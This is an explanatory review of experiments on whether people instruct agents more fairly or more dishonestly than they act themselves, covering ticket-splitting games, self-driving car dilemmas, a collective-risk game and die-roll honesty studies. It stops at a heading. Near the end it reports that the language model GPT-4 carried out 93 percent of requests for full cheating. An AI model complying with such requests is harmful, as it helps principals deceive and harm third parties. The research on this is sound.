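# Why people program agents more fairly than they would act themselves

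## Acting, instructing and the games used to compare them

Someone who has 20 lottery tickets to share with a stranger can decide on the spot how many to hand over, or tell a computer program in advance how many to hand over for them. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists, psychologists and economists have run experiments to see whether people choose alike in the two situations, and have often found that they do not. In several experiments, people told the program to be fairer or more cooperative than other people were when acting for themselves. In others, they told it to be greedier or less honest.

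The ticket comparison comes from *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018). They recruited 197 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person 20 tickets in each of two games, for a separate $30 lottery per game. Some participants made their offers directly. Others set their offers beforehand in a "computer agent", which then made them. Averaged over the two games, people who used an agent offered about 7.2 tickets and people who acted directly offered about 6.4.

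In this research, the principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent, or delegate, carries out the principal's instructions toward other people, and is usually a program but in some experiments a human. Direct action means choosing for oneself when the situation arises. The gap between instruction and action is the difference between what people tell an agent to do and what they do themselves in the same situation. In the ticket experiment, each participant either instructed an agent or acted directly, so the gap of 0.8 tickets is a difference between two groups' averages and does not show that any one person was inconsistent.

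The agents in these early experiments had little discretion. In a two-page conference version of the same work, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) explain that by "programming" they mean giving high-level instructions, not writing code. In the ticket task, participants chose an offer and the agent made exactly that offer, so the agent's judgement cannot have produced the gap. The only partial exception was a bargaining task, in which the researchers told participants that the agent would use machine learning to extrapolate from their example decisions. Later experiments have given agents more discretion. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could set a broad goal or supply training examples than when they had to dictate each action. Results from agents that follow exact instructions may therefore not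 apply to agents that interpret them.

### The games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders usually refuse offers of around 20 percent. A responder who cared only about tickets would instead accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer one ticket.

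A generous offer in the ultimatum game is hard to interpret because it may be fair-minded or merely prudent. The "other participant" in the ticket experiment was a script that accepted any offer of 10 or more, accepted 8 or 9 three times in four, accepted 4 to 7 one time in four, and refused anything lower. Against that script, a selfish proposer does best by offering half. Offering 10 leaves 10 tickets for certain, while offering 8 leaves 12 with a probability of three quarters (9 on average) and offering 4 leaves 16 with a probability of one quarter (4 on average). The participants did not know the script, but anyone with a rough idea of how people react to low offers had a selfish reason to make a relatively high one.

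The impunity game removes that reason. The responder can still refuse, but the refusal is symbolic because the responder gets nothing and the proposer still keeps their own share. If the proposer offers 3 of 20 tickets, a refusal leaves the responder with none and the proposer with 17. In the dictator game, the other player has no move and receives whatever the first player gives, so the same offer gives them 3 tickets.

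| Game | If the responder accepts | If the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Proposer 17, responder 3 | Proposer 0, responder 0 |
| Impunity | Proposer 17, responder 3 | Proposer 17, responder 0 |
| Dictator | Proposer 17, recipient 3 (no consent needed) | No refusal possible |

Participants in the ticket experiment offered 8.3 tickets on average in the ultimatum game and 5.3 in the impunity game. About three tickets of the ultimatum offer therefore seem intended to avoid refusal, which provides a scale for judging a gap of 0.8.

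De Melo and colleagues left out the dictator game because its second player has nothing to decide, but it appears in experiments with human delegates. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats it as a pure measure of prosociality, the willingness to give up something of one's own to benefit another person or a group. The recipient cannot reward or punish the giver, so someone interested only in money would give nothing, yet people rarely give nothing. A common explanation is that they feel pressure to follow a fairness norm, the shared expectation that people split money about equally and refuse very unequal splits, and find it psychologically uncomfortable to depart from it.

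Other experiments use social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by being selfish but all lose if everyone is. Suppose four neighbours have 10 coins each and may put any number of them into a common pot. A benefactor doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Someone who puts in *c* coins, when the group's total is *C*, ends up with 10 − *c* + *C*/2. If everyone puts in everything, each neighbour finishes with 20 coins. If one keeps all 10 coins while the other three put in everything, that neighbour finishes with 25 and the others with 15. Whatever the others do, a person who puts in nothing finishes with 5 coins more than if they had put in everything. But if all four put in nothing, they finish with 10 each instead of 20.

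The collective-risk dilemma is a related game in which the group tries to avoid a loss, and researchers use it to represent problems like climate change. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone has a 90 percent chance of losing what they have left. If all six give 2 units every round, they reach the target exactly and each keeps 20.

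A player can still gain by freeloading. If the other five give 24 units each, the sixth can give nothing and keep all 40. But contributing is sometimes the selfish choice. If the other five give 20 each, for a total of 100, a sixth player who also gives 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who gives nothing has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, worth 4 units on average. If the others give nothing, a lone contributor cannot reach 120 and has no selfish reason to try. So when groups acting through agents reach the target more often, as they did in this study, the reason could be better coordination as much as greater concern for others.

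The instructions in this game were also more detailed than a single number. Some principals picked one of five ready-made agents, including one that always gave 4, one that never gave anything and one that reciprocated what the group did. Others adjusted a template, which let them write rules such as "give 4 if the rest of the group gave less than 10 last round". The principals took no further part once play began.

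### Deciding in advance without an agent

Experimenters were asking people for instructions of this kind long before anyone gave them to an agent. In the strategy method, people state in advance what they would do in every case that could arise, whereas in the direct-response method they respond only to the case that does arise. In the ultimatum game, for example, a responder using the strategy method marks each possible offer "accept" or "refuse", while under direct response they see one offer and answer it. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the idea to the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1967 had participants first play a game to get to know it and then write out a complete plan for it. Most experimenters now skip the practice rounds.

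Researchers use the strategy method, in which players decide in advance, partly because it collects more data than direct response. In one experiment that Brandts and Charness describe, 66 pairs played a game in which the first player could either end the game or pass the decision to the second. Only five passed, so direct response would have yielded five decisions by second players, while the strategy method yielded 66. Selten also hoped the method would elicit more thoughtful choices, but those may not be the choices people make in the heat of the moment. Standard game theory predicts no difference between the methods. Critics find the strategy method too "cold" to represent real encounters, and the evidence is divided. Sixteen of the 29 comparisons in Brandts and Charness's survey showed no difference, and in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an experiment with over 8,000 participants,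 deciding in advance did not change how readily people refused unfair offers.

The strategy method differs little from delegation. In a later experiment in the 2018 paper, de Melo and colleagues had some responders instruct an agent and others simply report their decisions ahead of time. Both groups went through the possible offers in advance, and the main difference was whether the instructions mentioned an agent. The two methods were nearly identical in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, a study of repeated social dilemmas. There, the strategy method consisted of submitting a simple computer program, which played the game and determined the participant's payoff. If people decide the same way with and without an agent, so long as they decide beforehand, then the agent itself may explain very little of the gap in fairness between programming an agent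 and acting directly.

### What "fair" covers

Researchers in this field use "fair" for several kinds of behaviour, and a person can show one without the others. The most familiar is giving more, such as offering 10 tickets instead of 6. But de Melo and colleagues follow the usual definition in behavioural economics, which counts people as fair if they act in line with a fairness norm, whether by making equal offers or by refusing unequal ones. In the earlier paper *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) state that they predict a greater concern for fairness when people act through agents, but not greater generosity.

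People may admire the principle of refusing unfair treatment, but refusing is not obviously prosocial, and an agent instructed to refuse is not kinder for it. A responder who turns down 3 tickets in the ultimatum game gives up those 3 and destroys the proposer's 17. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses loses 3 tickets, benefits nobody and turns a split of 17 to 3 into one of 17 to 0.

The ambiguity gets worse in bargaining, where toughness can be read as fair or unfair. In 2004 Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and Shavit Talman reported that people made higher demands through an agent than in person in a negotiation game. The 2018 paper lists this among the findings that people program agents to be less fair, though in 2016 the same team had suggested that a concern for fairness might explain it. Which reading is right depends on what the other side was offering, so we can't tell from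 harder bargaining alone whether people were fairer through agents or in person.

Cooperating with a group also differs from being fair, because it can produce a very unequal result. In the example of the four neighbours, someone who pays in all 10 coins while the rest keep theirs finishes with 5 coins, and the others finish with 15 each. Someone who holds back until the others pay their share can claim to be acting fairly, although the group may do worse for it.

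### Explanations on offer

There are four main accounts of why people might instruct an agent more fairly than they would act.

- Instructing brings out considered values: people who must decide ahead of time think the matter through, and so state a considered preference, one they would stand by on review.
- Instructing protects reputation and self-image: an agent is a lasting representative of its principal, so people want its conduct to reflect well on them, whether in others' eyes or in their own (choosing an act partly for what it tells oneself about one's character is known as self-signalling).
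- Instructing puts consequences at a distance: the cost of being fair feels remote when someone else will incur it later on one's behalf, and fairness is easier to promise than to pay for.
- Instructing changes the game: fixed instructions are a commitment device, an arrangement that stops a person from departing later from a choice made earlier, so the principal cannot give in to temptation or retaliate halfway through.

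The last account is prominent in work on groups. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation can work as a commitment device, and the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) interprets a series of delegation experiments the same way. The third account is awkward because researchers had previously used psychological distance (how remote a person, event or outcome feels) mostly to explain why people treat others *worse*. Gratch said in a USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), that, based on earlier work on human intermediaries, the team had expected agents to make people more selfish.

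De Melo, Marsella and Gratch have stressed different explanations. In 2016 they favoured social image and long-term consequences. They argued that an agent represents a person's values and may meet many counterparts, so people program it with their reputation in mind. By 2018 they favoured deliberation and norms, arguing that a person who programs an agent has to find rules that hold consistently across every situation that might arise, and uses a social norm to supply them. They now doubted the reputation account because their participants were anonymous and met each counterpart at most once. That objection is reasonable, but the same was true of the experiment they reported in 2016. The newer account also has a weakness, because it fits responders, who had to consider a whole list of offers, better than proposers, who chose a single offer in each game whether or not they used an agent.

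In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) then studied a social dilemma with self-driving cars. They argued that people cooperate more when programming a machine because doing so makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. The explanations differ partly in emphasis, since the 2016 paper already included the idea that distance helps people see the "big picture", which is consistent with both later accounts. But the difference matters for the principal, because someone who has thought harder about what is right gives the agent a different kind of instruction from someone who has only lost sight of the reward they are giving up.

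## Experiments in which people instructed agents more fairly

### Larger offers

The gap in the ticket experiment was small and barely statistically significant. De Melo and colleagues (2018) report that people offered an average of 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 directly (p = .043). If agents made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in 23. The standard errors in the paper imply a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.6 tickets. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations of people's offers, which psychologists usually count as small.

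The researchers had started with two opposing predictions, that the distance of acting through an agent would make people less fair and that planning ahead would make them fairer. A difference in either direction would therefore have matched one of them, although the p-value already allows for both directions.

The experiment also led half the participants to believe they were dealing with another person, and the other half with a computer agent acting for another person. Participants offered people 7.27 tickets on average and agents 6.34. Dealing with an agent lowered offers slightly more than instructing one raised them. If the two effects simply add, someone who uses an agent to deal with another person's agent will offer about 6.8 tickets, and someone who deals directly with a person will offer about 6.9. The extra generosity could therefore disappear once both sides use agents. De Melo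 and colleagues suggest that designers could get people to treat agents better by reminding them of the human behind the agent, but they did not test this here.

The researchers report that people also offered more through agents in the impunity game, so fear of refusal is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the p-value of .043 is for the average over both games, not the impunity game alone.

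### Firmer refusals

The difference was much larger among people who received offers. In their second experiment, de Melo and colleagues put 198 people in the role of responder and had a script offer each of them 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Some participants saw the offer and answered it themselves, while others went through the possible offers beforehand and marked which ones an agent should accept. Over the two games, people accepted these low offers 62 percent of the time when acting directly and 39 percent of the time through an agent. That 23-point gap has a confidence interval of about 12 to 34 points. The effect is about 0.6 standard deviations, twice the size of the effect on offers.

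The same team found a similar gap twice more. In another experiment in the 2018 paper, acceptance fell from 60 percent when people acted directly to 45 percent when they acted through an agent. A year earlier, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, had run the task with 145 people and added a group who gave their instructions to another participant instead of a computer. This group filled in the same kind of list, and their delegates had no stake in the outcome, since any tickets they won went to the person who instructed them. Under these conditions, acceptance was about the same through a human delegate (38 percent) as through a computer agent (37 percent), compared with 53 percent when people acted directly.

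These results are better established than the result on offers, but only the result on offers shows people giving more away. If the 23-percentage-point drop held when the ultimatum game is considered by itself, then for every 100 pairs who played through an agent, 23 more would get nothing, and 460 more tickets would go to neither player.

De Melo and colleagues accept that refusals waste resources, but argue that agents will still raise social welfare in the long run because a population that firmly refuses unfair offers will eventually receive fewer of them. This could be right, but only if proposers expect the firmness and offer more because of it. In the 2018 ticket experiment, proposers offered less to agents than to people, even though people were programming their agents to demand more. Perhaps proposers would learn after enough refusals, but none of these experiments could show this,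 because each participant met a counterpart at most once and a script played the other side.

### A tough buyer

The drawback of firmness is clearer in the team's negotiation experiment. In the 2018 paper, 96 people played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and bargained over the price, the warranty period and the length of the financing contract. Each issue had nine levels, and the best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller. Points became tickets for a $30 lottery only if the two sides agreed. The buyer was presented as another participant but was a script. Its first offer was worth 30 points, and its offers rose to 140 by the sixth round, when the negotiation ended without warning.

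Some sellers bargained directly, while others trained an agent by deciding how it should answer three example offers in each round, one each from a stubborn, a moderate and a generous buyer. The stubborn buyer's offers matched the script's exactly, so the researchers could compare what people told the agent to do with what the direct sellers did in response to the same offers.

Of the sellers who bargained directly, 44 percent reached agreement, compared with 23 percent of those who used an agent (p = .036), which works out to 21 of 48 sellers and 11 of 47. Between the first and last rounds, sellers who bargained directly lowered their demands by an average of 266 points, compared with 80 for those who used an agent. In the last round, agents still asked for an average of 484 points, compared with 307 in direct bargaining.

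Whether fair-minded or stubborn, that firmness did not benefit the sellers. The script's best offer was worth 140 points. If sellers could settle only by accepting one of its offers, those who bargained directly earned at most about 62 points on average, and those who used agents earned at most about 32. Firmness might have earned more against a real buyer who gave way under pressure, which the script could not do.

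Two features of the procedure could also have made the agents tougher, whatever their principals thought about fairness. Sellers who trained an agent saw the stubborn buyer's offers next to much better ones. In round six, for instance, the stubborn buyer's offer was worth 140 points and the generous buyer's was worth 405, and 140 looks worse beside 405 than alone. The training screen also had a row for "round 7 or beyond", which gave these sellers reason to think an agent could safely hold out in round six, though there was no seventh round. Sellers who bargained directly did not know when the negotiation would end either, but nothing had suggested to them that it would go past round six.

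The refusal experiments may have the same problem because they used a list of possible offers, and someone who sees 2 tickets and 10 tickets on one screen may find the 2 more insulting. This is supported by one of the team's own experiments, in which people who filled in the list without any agent refused about as often as people who instructed one. The offers experiment doesn't have this problem, because everyone in it just named a number.

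### Air conditioning at ten stops

Evidence that people give up more for others when they act through an agent must therefore come mainly from elsewhere. The largest source is the same team's 2019 study of self-driving cars. Carne reported in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the team ran five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in total. In each, participants chose between their own comfort and the environment, or between abstract equivalents.

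*Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, an article in the magazine Pacific Standard, describes the first experiment. Researchers recruited 96 Americans online, and each played a computer simulation with three other people. Each player's car stopped ten times, and the player had to decide whether to turn on the air conditioning each time. All four decided at the same moment and could not communicate. Half the participants decided at each stop, as drivers would, and half programmed their decisions into a self-driving car in advance.

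The choice was a prisoner's dilemma, which works like the four neighbours' common pot except that a player must either cooperate fully or not at all. Leaving the air conditioning off is prosocial in a way that refusing a poor offer is not, because the person bears all the discomfort and shares the benefit with three others.

Participants who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off. With 48 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages reaches significance only if the gap is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so the gap in this sample was probably somewhat larger than the gap in ticket offers. The true effect may well be smaller than the measured one, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overstate their effects. But the later experiments, which averaged about 280 people each, also showed the effect, including when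 participants could reprogram the car along the way.

Participants also rated themselves on a scale from selfish to selfless, and the effect did not depend on their ratings. Even people who described themselves as fairly selfish cooperated more when programming a car than when acting themselves. This counts against the explanation that the agent merely gave an outlet to people who already thought of themselves as generous.

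Participants may have cooperated more when programming a self-driving car because it made them think of clean technology and the environment, while an ordinary car made them think of an ordinary drive. The final experiment addresses this doubt fairly well. The researchers replaced the cars and air conditioning with an abstract social dilemma, and Carne reports that people who programmed their decisions again cooperated more, so the gap can appear without a driving scenario.

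The other doubt is that the participants never felt hot. Pacific Standard explains the result by saying that someone at a stoplight is more likely to reach for the air conditioning by reflex, to relieve their discomfort. But the participants were at their computers, and only what the game paid for the selfish choice could tempt them. If such a mild temptation produced a gap, real heat might produce a larger one. Real discomfort might also work differently, and people who have sat in a hot car might learn to program the air conditioning on.

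Zhi and Zhou (2022), in *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, later ran a version of the car study in China and again found more cooperation among people who programmed the car than among those who decided directly. The the finding therefore held with a different team and population. They also had the system start with preset decisions that participants could change. Participants' final choices were more cooperative when the presets were more cooperative. People's instructions to an agent thus depend partly on its initial settings, and a manufacturer that shipped its cars with selfish settings might cancel some of the gain in cooperation.

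Zhi and Zhou also compared their results with those of the earlier foreign studies. Their Chinese participants tended to mix cooperation and selfishness, while a large share of Western participants either cooperated completely or did not cooperate at all. Zhi and Zhou attribute the difference to the doctrine of the mean, the Confucian ideal of moderation. The comparison is weak evidence for this explanation because different teams ran the experiments at different times, and differences in recruitment, payment or screen design could also have produced the result. If many Western participants cooperate at either all ten stops or none, a higher average may mean that programming made some people switch from complete selfishness to complete cooperation and left the rest unchanged, rather than making everyone a little more cooperative.

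### Reaching a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues, a mostly Brussels-based team, compared four kinds of group in the collective-risk dilemma, with its target of 120 units.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people, directly | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six ready-made agents, each chosen by its principal | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents, each configured by its principal | 8 | 7 (88%) |
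| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

With so few groups, the rise in the success rate from 67 to 87 percent is weak evidence that using agents helped. Four of the 12 groups that played directly failed, as did two of the 15 that used ready-made agents. If the way of playing made no difference, at least four of the six failures would fall among the direct groups about 22 percent of the time. Fisher's exact test, which also counts splits in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, gives a p-value of about 0.36. Combining the groups that used configured agents with those that used ready-made ones, for 20 successes in 23, lowers the p-value only to about 0.20.

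The choice of comparison group also matters a good deal. The 12 direct groups came from an earlier experiment by the same team, so people were not randomly assigned to play directly or through an agent. In an even earlier run of the game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, only five of ten groups reached the target. Adding those ten groups to the comparison lowers the p-value for all the agent groups together to just under 0.05. That result is not reliable, because its significance depends on adding data from another team's experiment, more than a decade older.

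People's choices of agent are separate evidence, and in some ways better, because they reflect the decisions of 90 individuals rather than the outcomes of 15 groups. The researchers labelled the five ready-made agents only with letters, with no hint of which were fair. They had built a model from the behaviour of people who played directly to predict how common each type of conduct would be. Compared with that prediction, principals more often chose the agent that always gave the maximum of 4 units and the one that gave when others gave, and less often chose the one that never gave anything. The weakness is that the benchmark is a model's forecast, not a count of what a second group did with the same five options, so an error in the model would look like a change in behaviour.

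Limiting people to five agents might also have pushed them toward cooperation, since four of the five gave at least some of the time. The template avoided this problem because it allowed hundreds of combinations and made it easy to configure a selfish agent. Of the 48 people who used it, only about 8 percent configured an agent that never gave. About 31 percent had theirs give 2 units in every round whatever happened, which is an equal share of the target. This may be the clearest sign of a fairness norm in the study.

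The largest category, at 41 percent, is harder to interpret. These agents compensated. They gave more when the rest of the group had given too little, which helped the group, and less when it had given enough, which took advantage of the others. In presenting the results, the researchers say two of the less common variants can also count as cooperative, because those agents give something most of the time. But when they later discuss people who play directly, they call compensating strategies mostly selfish, because such players let others pay and do no more than necessary.

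Compensating rules can also fail for reasons that have little to do with anyone's motives. Suppose six identical agents each give 2 units in the first round, then give 4 whenever the other five gave fewer than 10 in the previous round, and otherwise give nothing. In round one, each agent's five partners give exactly 10, so all six agents give nothing in round two. They then give 4 each in round three, nothing in round four, and continue alternating. After ten rounds the account holds 12 + 4 × 24 = 108 units, 12 short of the target. If the agents had opened with 4 units instead of 2, they would have reached 120 exactly. Six people playing for themselves could make up a small shortfall near the end, but the agents' principals cannot intervene.

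In a follow-up study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) found that when players had only a limited set of actions to choose from, people who delegated contributed more than people who did not, even after experiencing more failure and inequality. But their groups did not reach the target more often. Some fell just short, which the researchers attribute to imprecise rules that nobody could correct during the game. The results support the claim that people give more generous instructions, but they are evidence against the claim that groups do better as a result.

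In the 2022 study, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that payoffs varied more among people who played through agents than among people who played directly. Some people's agents always gave 4 units but were grouped with agents that gave less, so those people ended up with less than others in their group. The instructions were fairer in terms of contributing to the group, but the results were less fair in terms of how equal the payoffs were.

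The researchers filled half the seats in the mixed groups with agents from successful groups, hoping these would draw the human players into cooperating, but the mixed groups succeeded about as often as people playing without agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 percent of the human players believed that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

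### Whether people would choose to delegate

After the game, Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked participants who had used an agent whether they would use one again or play for themselves. Most said they would rather play for themselves. People who had configured their own agent were more likely to say they would delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one, which suggests that some of the reluctance came from having too little control.

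Everyone in the agent conditions had to use an agent, as did the participants assigned to agents in de Melo's experiments, so the cooperative instructions are limited evidence about what would happen if delegation were optional. People who chose to delegate might differ from those who did not. Perhaps the most cooperative people would be happiest to commit themselves to a plan, while those who most wanted the freedom to hold back would keep playing directly. Or selfish people might delegate to avoid thinking about their choices. In either case, the average behaviour of agents would no longer show how instructing an agent changes a given person's choices.

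According to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis have designed a much larger study, with 3,200 participants, to separate these possibilities, and registered their plan in advance. Participants decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. The games include the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, and two games in which cooperating requires less sacrifice. In the snowdrift game, a person would rather do all the work than see nobody do it. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best for anyone who expects the other player to cooperate too. Terrucha and Köbis also compare agents that follow rules with agents built on large language models, which the experiments on tickets, cars and common accounts did not do.

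### Who took part and what they believed

De Melo's participants in the bargaining experiments were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk with an approval rate of at least 95 percent on earlier tasks. More than half in each experiment were between 22 and 34. They received $2 for taking part, plus a chance at a lottery prize. De Melo and colleagues defend the lottery by citing their own unpublished comparison, in which people playing a dictator game behaved no differently for lottery tickets than for direct payment. The participants in Brussels were mostly university students between 19 and 33, and the COVID-19 pandemic cut short the sessions with configured agents, leaving only eight such groups. So most of what we know comes from young adults playing for small sums. Random assignment makes the comparison within each bargaining experiment sound, but these experiments don't show whether a 60-year-old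 selling a house would have the same gap.

A more specific worry is that the bargaining experiments deceived participants. De Melo's team told them they would be playing against other participants or those participants' agents, and had them wait 30 to 45 seconds while a fictitious server "matched" them, but everyone actually played against a script. The team explained this afterwards, and a university ethics board had approved it. There was a good scientific reason to use a script, because it gave every responder an equally bad offer, so differences in acceptance cannot have come from differences in the offers. But experimental economists generally avoid deceiving participants, partly because people who suspect a trick may stop caring about a counterpart who might not exist.

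Such suspicion would lower everyone's generosity, but it would distort the gap only if it were stronger in one condition than in the other. It could be, because a participant supposedly facing a live stranger has more chances to notice something artificial than one who fills in a form beforehand. In the 2017 experiment, de Melo and colleagues checked that participants remembered whether they had acted directly, through a computer or through a person, but did not check whether they believed their counterpart was real. The Brussels experiments avoid the problem because the six people in a group really were playing with one another or with one another's agents.

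There is also less evidence for tasks other than dividing money and contributing to a group. In the 2018 paper, de Melo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld with a trust-revenge game, in which one player can entrust money to another and retaliate if the other abuses that trust. People who programmed agents trusted no more than people who played directly, and they took slightly more revenge. These results fit the refusals and the tough bargaining better than the larger offers. The comparison is imperfect because agents played only against agents and people only against people, and people may punish a person for a breach of trust more readily than they punish a machine.

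In all of these experiments, the person who instructed the agent was the one who stood to gain or lose. De Melo notes in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies release that governments and manufacturers will also help decide how real machines behave. He cites research on moral dilemmas in which people wanted other people's self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, even if that meant sacrificing the driver, but wanted their own car to protect the driver.

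## Experiments in which people instructed agents more selfishly or less honestly

### Reporting a die roll

In the experiments on tickets, cars and common accounts, people decided how much to give up for others. When people are tempted to lie, those who instruct a machine can behave much worse than those who act for themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll and are paid according to the number they report, in this case one cent per point. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, for which an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes were tiny, but other researchers have found that cheating on this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

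The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple machine agent to report for them. The first of these three wrote rules stating which number the agent should report for each of the six possible rolls. The second chose one of three sets of example reports to train the agent on. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

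| How participants reported | What they had to do to count as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Report every roll as it fell | About 95% |
| By writing rules | Ask for every roll to be reported as it fell | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | Choose the set in which every report matched the roll | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Set the dial to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

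A participant counted as a full cheat if the reports, the rules or the chosen examples were all sixes, or if the dial was set to "maximize profit". Any lesser dishonesty counted as partial cheating.

Köbis and colleagues had not expected the fall from 95 to 75 percent. They had predicted more cheating with the training examples and the dial, because these let people obtain false reports without spelling them out, which makes cheating feel less wrong. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" should have felt about as bad as telling the lie in person. An unpredicted result calls for more caution than a predicted one, but this one appeared again in a second study (p < .001 in both).

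It is also the result most relevant to the experiments with tickets. Writing the rules was nearly the same task as filling in the list of offers for de Melo's agents, because both meant giving exact instructions for each case to a program with no discretion. Yet people who filled in the list refused more unfair splits, while people who wrote the rules told more lies.

The second study had 801 participants, and those in the three delegation groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half of them delegated, however they had to give instructions, and the honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study. Those rates could be low partly because people who cheat like to delegate. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which dishonest people preferred to deal with a machine.

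Selection cannot explain the whole result, though. Of the 195 people who could write rules for an agent, 104 did, and 26 of them (about a quarter) asked for false reports. Even if the 91 who did not write rules all reported truthfully, 13 percent of the full group cheated, compared with about 5 percent of the group that had no agent. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 26 percent for the group offered training examples and 42 percent for the group offered the dial. In the first study, people could not choose whether to delegate, so selection cannot explain its result.

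### How comparable the scores are

The 95 and 75 percent figures are fairly comparable because participants in both groups chose the numbers themselves. The other two scores depend more on the options that the researchers offered. A participant choosing at random had a one-in-three chance of counting as honest when picking a set of training examples, and a one-in-seven chance, or about 14 percent, when setting the dial. The 15 percent who set the dial to "maximize accuracy" are therefore about as many as random choice would produce.

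Carelessness can't explain how many people set the dial to full cheating. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports a rate of between a third and a half. Even if that counts only people who cheated at all, a third of them is about 28 percent of the whole group, twice what random settings would give.

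The definition of honesty was also strict for the dial, since only its extreme setting counted as honest. A person who moved it one notch toward profit was classed as a partial cheat, although they may have meant to state a priority and not to ask for lies. If the notches were evenly spaced, one notch added about 4 cents to the total, the same as reporting a single 1 as a 5. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with other labels, "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and their main findings held when they compared the numbers reported instead of the three categories. So the order of the four conditions is probably right, but I would not read the drop from 95 to 15 percent as the share of people who become dishonest because they are given a dial.

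The task may also have made the people who reported for themselves more honest. They saw the die on a computer screen, so they could assume that the researchers knew the true number, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the task tends to increase honesty. The effect may have been strongest for people reporting for themselves, who could lie only by entering a false number just after the computer had shown them the real one. Because 95 percent of them were already honest, instructing an agent could hardly have increased honesty, whereas an average offer of 6.4 tickets out of 20 could have risen or fallen a lot.

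But the die-roll studies have some advantages over the earlier experiments. The researchers registered their plans in advance, deceived nobody, and recruited participants to resemble the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. The participants' average age was about 45, so they were not mainly students.

### Instructions in plain words

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a chatbot and once for a human agent. Afterwards they stated which numbers they had meant the agent to report. By that measure, participants asked for cheating in about 25 percent of the instructions, close to the rate among people who wrote exact rules. A language model that classified the texts put the figure at 26 percent, but human raters put it at 40 percent. Participants had some reason to play down what they had asked for, so 25 percent may be too low.

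People who wrote instructions in free text asked for cheating much less often than people who used the dial, however the texts were classified. They could have been as vague as the dial allowed, for example by writing "get me a good result" and leaving the rest to the agent. There was no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human (p = .12).

The same 390 people also reported ten rolls themselves, so each person's instructions could be compared with their own reports, which would be better evidence of a gap than a difference between groups. But the main text of the article compares the written instructions with the results of the first two studies and gives no honesty rate for these people's own reports. Köbis and colleagues conclude in general terms that people are more likely to request dishonesty from machines than to commit it themselves. Their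 figures show this directly for exact rules, training examples and the dial. For plain language, the evidence is a comparison between 25 percent dishonesty in one sample and 5 percent in two others.

A fourth study used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it. A 35 percent tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, which most of them strongly supported, so cheating harmed others, as selfishness does in the sharing games. The 695 people in the analysis intended the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and outside raters who read the instructions saw no difference.

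In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. In the Brussels experiment on the collective-risk dilemma, by contrast, people who chose among ready-made agents tended to pick the most generous one. People only had to pick an agent in both experiments, so the difference more likely comes from the task. A generous agent in Brussels could help its owner reach the shared target, whereas an honest agent in the die-roll task could only cost its owner money.

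Machines also complied with requests for full cheating more often than people did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the 2023 language model GPT-4 carried out 93 percent of these requests in the die-roll task. Human agents carried out 42 percent, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

### Programs that people wrote to bargain

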